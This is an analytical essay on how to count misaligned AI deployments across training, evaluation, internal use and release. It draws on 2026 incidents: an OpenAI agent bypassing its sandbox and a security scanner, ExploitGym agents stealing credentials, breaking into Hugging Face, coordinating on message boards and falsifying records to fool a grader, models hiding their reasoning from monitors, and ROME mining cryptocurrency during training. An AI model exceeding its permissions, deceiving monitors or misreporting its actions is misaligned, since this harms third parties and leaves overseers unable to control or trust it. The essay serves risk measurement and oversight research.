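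In June, Anthropic (2026) still rated the alignment risk from its next model, Mythos 5, as "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a new company-wide assessment followed on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used this assessment to raise its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists among the assessment's disclosures a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. This case is a problem for the April argument, which relied on monitoring to catch whatever the model attempted.

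### What outside reviewers disputed

METR reviewed unredacted versions of both the 2025 pilot and the February report on Opus 4.6. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement was over whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

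In a passage quoted by Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news, Anthropic said it did not think such awareness was preventing it from learning about important problems in Opus 4.6. It cited better tests, interpretability tools and the model's behaviour in real pilot use.

METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A model that only staff have used cannot have such a record. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, and the company named real internal use as its primary protection against being misled. This is partly reasonable, since the staff's requests were genuine. But the evidence arrived only after internal deployment had begun, so it could not have supported the decision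 to begin.

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, questioned how well the Mythos Preview assessment supports its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that it would probably have noticed if the model were consistently misaligned. Redwood also wrote that models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and that this makes the quality of the current assessments less critical.

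METR was harsher about the section of the February company-wide report on the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about model use. Neither the section nor METR's review applies to Mythos Preview, even though staff began using that model in February, six weeks before Anthropic published an assessment of its internal use.

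### When each count registers the model

| Count | Mythos Preview counts as deployed from | Model-days before 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-lifecycle count | Almost certainly before 24 February; exact date not public | Probably more than 42 |
| Internal-use count | 24 February | 42 |
| Release-only count | 7 April at the latest | None, or some if the outside pilot counts |

The whole-lifecycle date depends on when the model could first act on real systems during training. Anthropic found that the model sometimes reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to prevent this, but has not published when this first happened.

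The start date for a release-only count is uncertain because of the outside pilot. If the pilot users were using the model for work and not only examining it, the model counts as released from the day they got it, which was between 24 February and 7 April. A release-only count therefore leaves out at most 42 model-days of internal use, if the successive versions are treated as one model.

Those 42 days include most or all of the period in which staff used the worst-behaved versions. If "a few dozen" incidents means about 36, and all of them happened before the announcement, there were about six a week. A model-day is a crude unit, though, because a day when staff ran ten agents counts the same as a day when they ran thousands.

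An analyst who thinks the remaining shortcuts in the final version of Mythos Preview are serious enough to make it misaligned would record one misaligned deployment under both the release-only and internal-use counts, with start dates up to six weeks apart. If the later training fixed the problem well enough, and the analyst excludes the pilot, only the internal-use count includes a misaligned deployment.

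## OpenAI's long-running model and other models kept inside the company

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The company had built the model to work on its own for very long periods. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that the same model had acted against instructions during limited internal use. The company had paused staff access and since restored some of it.

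Mythos Preview entered the release-only count after six weeks. OpenAI's model was still internal when the company published its account, so a release-only count up to that date excludes it.

### A public post and a blocked credential

One failure happened during the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step's adjustment. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead, even though its sandbox should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness that let it post.

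OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record entries, from 3,030 training steps down to 2,890, cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark. Opus had read the post and used the method.

The harm was slight, and the other entrants presumably benefited. OpenAI could pause its model and close the post, but it could not undo the disclosure of the method.

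In another case, the model was working on a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model kept the scanner from recognising the credential it was using. It stated this purpose both to the user and in its written reasoning.

That openness makes a hidden agenda an unlikely explanation. Like the early versions of Mythos Preview, the model was misaligned only in the broader sense that it knowingly got around limits its developer had set.

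It is less clear whether the incident happened during evaluation or internal use. OpenAI describes the speedrun as an internal evaluation but presents the incident as a lesson from internal use. An analyst who sorts individual events by stage would put the GitHub post under evaluation, so only the whole-lifecycle count would include it. If the analyst counts models instead, this one belongs in the internal-use count either way, because staff were using it.

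OpenAI's own wording is consistent with counting internal use as deployment. The company wrote that it had "paused internal deployment of the new model", and it treats limited use by staff as the first step of what it calls iterative deployment.

### What the tests had missed

OpenAI had tested the model before these failures, but its evaluations had not captured this behaviour. One reason it gives is that evaluations designed for models with shorter tasks can miss what a persistent model does. In the speedrun, for example, a test that stopped after half an hour would have shown only a failed attempt to post on GitHub. OpenAI has not published how long its earlier tests ran.

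The company's controls had a related weakness. Many safety controls for AI assistants check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. Over hours or days, a model can take many steps that each look acceptable but together lead to a result nobody would have approved. It can also learn which actions the controls miss.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

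- It turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in later use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, because its models had been losing track of them.
- It added a monitor that examines a whole run for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue.
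- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and of when the monitor had stepped in.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a "small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It published no numbers for these results. It cautioned that the model might not repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay, partly because of randomness and imperfect reconstructions.

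A small set of replays cannot rule out that the safeguards miss serious misaligned actions. If the replays contained 20 such actions, safeguards that miss one in ten would still catch all 20 about 12 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). The real chance of a misleading perfect score may be higher, because OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying these failures and then tested them on situations where the failures had occurred. New kinds of failure would be a harder test. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford made a similar point about a later OpenAI model in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place, and asked for evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

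OpenAI rated the three missed cases low-severity. In one, the model started another agent with looser permissions than the job required. In another, it entered other machines belonging to its user without good reason, and tried but failed to enter other employees' machines. In the third, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on one machine, but the command timed out. In the last two cases, something other than the monitor limited the damage. An analyst who grades incidents by what the model attempted might rate them more severely than OpenAI did.

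OpenAI then restored limited access. As of 20 July, after several weeks of renewed use, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and the company has been adjusting it to interrupt less often. OpenAI did not say when access began, paused or resumed, or how many staff were using the model. Its account is therefore enough to count one misaligned model in internal deployment, but not to calculate a rate per day of use.

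### Learning from use

OpenAI explains this by saying that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". A company should therefore test a model, give it to a few people under close monitoring, and be ready to withdraw it. It can then turn failures that appear in use into tests for the next model. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports this, since its 24-hour review also missed the behaviour that worried the company most.

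The drawback is that staff use reveals a fault only when the fault occurs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model does something seriously wrong once in 5,000 sessions. A test of 500 sessions has about a 10 per cent chance of catching it. If staff run 20,000 sessions, the fault is about 98 per cent likely to appear, but it will happen four times on average. Stopping when the fault is first noticed reduces that number, but how much depends on the monitoring. If the monitors notice half of the occurrences, the fault will happen twice, on average, before anyone reacts.

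Finding a fault like the GitHub post while a small group of staff is using the model is acceptable, and far better than finding it after release, when many more people are using it. This way of finding faults is much less acceptable if the first occurrence could do lasting damage, for instance by corrupting the training data of the next model. Good behaviour during limited use is also weak evidence against scheming, because a model that was hiding its aims would have every reason to behave while few people were using it and monitors were reading everything. OpenAI's model wrote down what it was doing, which made its misbehaviour easier to spot.

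OpenAI's argument is therefore a good reason to count internal use. If some failures first appear when staff use a model, a risk estimate that starts at release leaves out the period when the company expects to find them.

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI began testing alignment earlier. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model released later that year, the company introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", along with monitoring of full runs, including the model's written reasoning. A model that fails such an evaluation should not reach staff, which would lower the internal-use count for a good reason. But the evaluation can block a model only for faults it detects, and OpenAI's tests had missed the long-running model's faults.

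### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026) first reported this in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but it had done poorly in alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

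News organisations disagreed over how final the decision was. The Associated Press called it a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. Zeff's account also suggests a cancellation, since the company planned to focus on making future, more capable models safer.

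A model that misreports its actions and exceeds its instructions is misaligned in the sense used here, although OpenAI had found the problem before any customer encountered it. But Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Baronchelli supported the decision and compared it to a carmaker holding back a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail.

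That comparison works for customers. Whether it covers the company depends on whether OpenAI's staff were already driving the car, and there is little public evidence about that. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its model development to be safe inside the company as well as after release, which is a statement of intent and does not reveal who was using the model. The circumstantial evidence points both ways:

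- OpenAI rolled out GPT-6 Astra to its own staff weeks before launch. GPT-6.1 Astra was only days or weeks from launch when the company dropped it, so on the same schedule many employees would already have had it.
- OpenAI's new process was meant to stop models with alignment problems from reaching staff. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed at that stage, employees may only have tested it. The concerns could equally have come from later tests, after staff had started work with it.

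The table below shows how much depends on the answer. The dates before December are invented, except for 28 September. The table assumes that GPT-6.1 Astra was misaligned throughout, and it adds a case in which OpenAI releases the model anyway.

| What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra | Misaligned models, release-only count | Misaligned models, internal-use count | Days of staff use by 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
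| Staff only tested it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff worked with it from 31 August and stopped on 28 September | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Staff worked with it from 31 August and carried on | 0 | 1 | 96 |
| Staff worked with it from 31 August and carried on; OpenAI released it on 12 October | 1 | 1 | 96 |

The whole-lifecycle count includes the model in every row, provided that some of its training or tests let it act on real systems.

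Shelving the model reduces the release-only count from one to zero, which reflects a benefit to customers, who never encountered the fault. But the count is also zero in each of the first three rows, whether staff used the model for 96 days or not at all, so an analyst can't use it to tell whether the decision made OpenAI itself any safer.

A company can restrict internal use as well as release. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the company's label for the most dangerous level of hacking skill. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The stated reason was the model's capabilities, not misalignment, but the pause could still reduce exposure inside the company,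 which delaying a release alone does not do.

A model that passed its tests as a single agent could still behave differently in ordinary staff use. Baronchelli pointed out that tests of single agents cannot always predict how a group will behave, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. An employee who runs twenty agents on the same project may create conditions the tests never covered.

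### The models in Axios's November report

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra and announced that it had cancelled the launch. Companies may keep other models internal without announcing it. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had made public. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release such models safely. Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

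The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They said the most advanced ones had repeatedly hidden their reasoning or replaced it with a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, OpenAI's experience with its long-running model, which announced what it was doing, may be a poor guide to what monitors will catch in its successors.

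These are serious claims, but they come from anonymous sources, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. Mills gives no rates and does not say how many such models exist or how many people use them. The report does not establish that every unreleased model is misaligned, so an analyst should not include them all in a count based on it.

There is firmer evidence that staff use unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used a "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Such work counts as internal deployment, even though the mathematics became public. Mills adds that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including an intrusion at the AI company Hugging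 Face.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases reduce exposure inside the company only if OpenAI also withholds the models from its staff.

Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models as well as what it releases. The spokesperson also said that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. These remarks come close to endorsing the whole-lifecycle count, at least as a statement of where the risk lies. The spokesperson did not say how much Anthropic's staff use its unreleased models.

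Mills also describes a possible compromise in which the most capable models stay inside the companies and outsiders get access through products for business, science and mathematics. This would make release harder to define. If a product sends customers' questions to the model and returns its answers, outsiders are using the model, and the release-only count should include it even if the product has another name. The model remains internal, regardless of the number of customers, if the company's staff run it and sell only the finished proof or drug design.

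## The Hugging Face intrusion by a research model never meant for release

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, its security staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

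### Warnings before the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI ran the test without its production safety filters to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through a shared internal service.

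In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traced the problem with that service back to training runs in May, when agents used it to leave each other notes and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this late that month.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to the test and an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage, and on 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the service. The responders took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board.

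OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of this to poor escalation. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. OpenAI could have switched the agents off on 27 June, but staff saw no need to.

### The break-in and the shutdowns

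On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents used stolen credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on dozens of its production servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

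| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start stopping the test |
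| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work with the research model's family and locked its weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another checkpoint from the family still running and shuts it down |

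Hugging Face stopped the intrusion a week before OpenAI knew who was responsible. Reuters reported that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had contained it, contacted the FBI and gone public. OpenAI said this account contained inaccuracies but did not specify them, according to the technology site CTech. The dates in OpenAI's report support Reuters's order of events. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July, but that activity was inside OpenAI.

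By then, agents were gaining administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. In a separate test run the same day, a third model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the third model as an internal model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model for release. This model had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but its actions show that stopping a misaligned agent does not necessarily end the danger, because another model can use what the agent left behind.

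### How the counts classify the models

The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few employees used it, for internal research. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it called the model a "pre-release model", which suggests that customers would eventually get it. A week later, the company clarified that it had never intended to release the model.

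| Model | Release-only count | Internal-use count | Whole-lifecycle count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research model | No | Yes, because a few staff used it | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third model, active only in OpenAI's systems | No | Only if staff used it for work | Yes |

It is not entirely certain that the research model should be counted as internal use. If "internal research" means that employees studied the model rather than using it to study other things, their use was closer to evaluation. An analyst who counts only widespread staff use would exclude the model either way.

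A risk estimate could also count the same model twice, because OpenAI has named neither the research model nor the long-running one. They are probably different models, since OpenAI announced the long-running model's mathematical result in May and began training the research model with reinforcement learning in May or June.

GPT-5.6 Sol counts as deployed on any definition, but it is harder to say whether it counts as misaligned. One of its agents ran commands on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI approved of neither action, so the model is misaligned in the broad sense. But this happened in a test without the model's usual safeguards, so an analyst who judges released models as configured in production could reasonably decide that it isn't misaligned.

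If the analyst counts events instead of models, the intrusion belongs to evaluation, like the long-running model's GitHub post, and only the whole-lifecycle count includes it. Even the internal-use count would leave out what OpenAI considers the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorised attack. This omission is a strong argument for counting evaluation runs as well as staff use.

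### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist spend six days on its premises studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on the week of 7 to 13 July. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report.

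The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They found that it made errors and judged the agents in the transcripts too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. Roughly 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to misbehave, because the number of agents launched on each model is not public. If GPT-5.6 Sol also made up 5 per cent of the agents launched, the two models were equally likely to join.

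Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. None alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that had considered doing so.

At least 96 agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the test's automated grader, with very little about hiding from people. This fits cheating better than a hidden long-term aim, although the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The falsification also makes any misbehaviour rate calculated from transcripts less reliable, since the agents may have altered the transcripts.

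The attack faded partly by chance. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, and nobody has explained why. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

The events of those few days can be counted as one intrusion, two models, about 700 agents or 17,600 actions. Agents are a particularly poor unit for a rate because they did not join the attack independently of one another. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, to take an invented figure, 3.5 per cent joined. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. The board was a common cause, like the earthquake at Fukushima. Without it, the share that joined might have been close to zero.

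### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but such tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (93/198 divided by 7/700).

Many of these tasks were probably impossible. An agent that couldn't succeed in the permitted way rarely gave up, and the longer it worked, the more likely it was to explore its surroundings and find the board. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than any customer gets.

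ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. That is well above 198. If the estimate is right, models had obtained the correct flag for dozens of these tasks by some other route. OpenAI's grader would not have detected this, because it checked only whether the flag was correct.

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI had never switched on. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about the grader, whereas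 OpenAI's first announcement had described a hunt for test solutions.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents all at once. The combination was unusual, and the test also asked for hacking, which most jobs do not, but the individual conditions are fairly common. Employees and customers also set tasks that an agent cannot finish within the rules, for instance because a file is missing or the agent lacks a password. Agents had also improvised message boards before July, during the training runs in May.

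### The 100-fold drop in the production configuration

After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. The company compared the light instructions it gives research models with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT set-up could reduce this rate more than 100-fold. In preliminary experiments, the set-up for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, also reduced it more than 100-fold.

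OpenAI also found that its production filters would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe. Codex has an optional mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. In early trials, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

These results are good evidence that the same model can behave very differently in different surroundings, so it would be a mistake to apply the rate at which agents misbehaved in July to customers' use of GPT-5.6 Sol.

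These results are much weaker evidence that released models are safe. OpenAI published the ratio without the two rates behind it, and an analyst would need both to adjust an estimate for configuration. A 100-fold drop leaves a rate of one in 500 if the model compromises infrastructure in one of every five runs under research conditions, but one in a million if it starts at one in 10,000. OpenAI also wrote that the tendency "can drop" 100-fold, which may describe the best result rather than the typical one. It did not name the model it tested. The comparison used ExploitGym tasks, so it does not give a rate for ordinary work in either setting.

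If the production configuration removes 99 per cent of the problem, a count that starts at release covers models only where they are best protected. The ExploitGym agents had none of that protection, and models that staff use outside the production configuration may have only some of it.

Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning during most internal coding work and many of its largest training runs, but not during these tests. The company calculates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in trial-and-reward training or evaluation.

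This would probably have helped in July, when the agents were very open about what they were doing. It may help less with later models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour.

### Further disclosures in August and September

In August, OpenAI disclosed further incidents, at outside organisations that were testing its models' hacking skills. A misconfigured environment had let the models reach the public internet. These incidents happened during evaluation, so only the whole-lifecycle count includes them as events.

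In early September, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also run a message board on a German wiki. SiliconANGLE explains that OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security breach and announced it a day after making the connection, but saw the wiki activity as another example of a kind of misalignment it had already described in its research. OpenAI admitted that this distinction was becoming harder to maintain, and that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment.

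This is a serious problem for counting incidents. The public record will contain most of the events that damage another company, because the victim can report them too. But it may contain few of the milder events, which would be frequent enough to estimate a rate from.

OpenAI promised a reporting framework that would cover training, evaluation and deployment, and published its first reports under it on 16 September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the six incidents as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) highlights one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient".

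An analyst needs to know the stage at which each of the six incidents happened before adding it to a total. These reports could add up to six events to a release-only count, or none. The framework is also voluntary, so a rise in next year's figure might mean that models had become worse or that OpenAI had become more willing to report.

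## Unwanted actions during training runs

The note-passing that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion began in OpenAI's training runs in May. If those runs count as deployment, OpenAI had a misaligned deployment about two months before the intrusion.

### How reward can favour a forbidden shortcut

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of an AI agent called ROME, describes the usual cycle for training a model by reinforcement learning. The agent gets a task and a computing environment, takes an action such as running a command, sees the result, and continues until the attempt ends. A scoring program gives the attempt a reward. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, and the adjusted model starts the next round. The system that hosted ROME's environments can run tens of thousands of them at once.

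Training environments run on real computers, and many tasks require the agent to install software or look something up, so sandboxes often have some connection to other systems. At OpenAI, some training tasks allowed limited browsing, while others were supposed to have no internet access.

The reward usually depends on the result of an attempt and not on how the agent got it. A simplified model of training shows why that matters. Suppose each round changes the odds that the agent takes a shortcut as follows:

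new odds = old odds × (success rate of the shortcut ÷ success rate of the proper method)

Suppose an agent at first tries the shortcut in one attempt in 1,000, and the shortcut always works. If the proper method works half the time, the odds of taking the shortcut double each round, and after three rounds the agent takes it in about 0.8 per cent of attempts. If the task is so badly set up that the proper method works only one time in twenty, the odds grow twentyfold each round, and the figure after three rounds is about 89 per cent. Real training moves in much smaller steps, and designers can penalise shortcuts that they notice. But the comparison shows why broken tasks are a particular problem, since only the shortcut is rewarded when the proper method fails.

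### A spreadsheet and a missing protein file

In May, OpenAI's agents took unwanted actions while working on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using instructions that linked to files on Google Drive. It could not open the files because it had no internet access, though OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through the shared internal service that supplied software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the service.

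Four days later, an agent in another run needed a protein database file but could not get it. It worked out that agents elsewhere might have a copy and left a note on the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May, a second agent in the same experiment needed the same file. This experiment did have internet access, through a system that OpenAI controlled. The agent searched Hugging Face's website and tried to find the file using a login credential that a user of the site had left exposed.

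Other agents found the notes and added their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all shared credentials for the package service to download software. By 26 May, agents had also used a weakness in the service to get onto the internet, partly with information from the notes.

Also on 26 May, agents found six more exposed credentials and used them to create a repository and a small application on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes this activity as part of "an unrelated research workload" and does not call it a training run, so an analyst who sorts events by stage can't be sure which stage it belongs to. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity was connected to the July intrusion.

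The direct harm in May appears to have been small, but the activity continued into June.

OpenAI trained the research model behind the July intrusion during the weeks when this first message board existed. The company thinks this experience probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents during the test. Shutting down a training run does not remove what the model has already learned from it.

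### What rose during training

After the intrusion, OpenAI used AI monitors to search millions of transcripts from past training and tests for similar behaviour. The monitors looked at the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions and final answers. In runs that contributed to the research model, they found that:

- Cheating on tasks became more common as training went on.
- Probing of computer systems beyond the task also became more common, especially when the tools an agent expected were missing or broken.
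- The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

OpenAI's text gives the direction of these trends but not the rates. OpenAI calls improvised communication between agents rare, so the sharp rise may have started from a very low level.

Two of OpenAI's examples show how a reward could reinforce this behaviour. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the testing set-up that let it read the original, which it copied into its answer. OpenAI quotes the agent's reasoning beforehand: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." The agent received a high reward. In the other, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the page it was using had no way to set the time. The agent explored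 its environment, discovered that its browser had far more control over the machine than it needed, and was rewarded after using that control to change the time.

Most of the cheating was much milder, such as finding an answer on a public website or in the history of a piece of code. OpenAI notes that users often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what counts as cheating.

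The rising trends are to be expected if training reinforced the behaviour. They are weaker evidence about training in general, because OpenAI chose runs that had led to a known failure and tuned its monitors to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in it. An agent may also probe more because it has become more capable. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would need to compare similar runs with and without the flawed tasks.

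### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

Another developer had encountered something similar by the end of 2025 while training ROME, an open-source agent based on the Qwen3 model and intended mainly for writing software. The firewall of the developer's cloud provider, Alibaba Cloud, reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach other machines on the internal network. Other traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large numbers of calculations.

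The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself.

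*Let It Flow* reports that the agent diverted graphics processors, the chips used for training, to cryptocurrency mining. In one case, it also opened a connection that could have let an outsider control a machine remotely. None of the tasks included instructions to do either. The paper mentions higher costs, lost computing power, and legal and reputational risk as consequences.

This is good evidence that an agent can affect real systems during training, since a firewall and the training logs independently recorded the same events. The explanation is less certain. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning, meaning that the agent learned it as a means to some other end. But they also found that the tasks did not require mining, and they do not show that it ever raised a reward. OpenAI's agents had a clear reason to look outside, because they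 were missing a file, but it is much harder to see what ROME's agent gained from mining. The team's account does not give the number of incidents or the amount of computing power lost, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

The developers ran each task in its own sandbox with restricted network access. They learned of the problem from the cloud provider's firewall, "not from training curves", the charts that show whether a model is improving. A developer who watched only those charts might have missed it.

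The team then collected examples of unsafe behaviour and built tasks that could lead an agent to cut corners, for instance by changing protected system files. It wrote safe solutions to these tasks for use in later training. ROME has since been released, and its developers use it in their own coding product. The release-only count therefore includes ROME but not the mining, which happened during training and is included only in the whole-lifecycle count.

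### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

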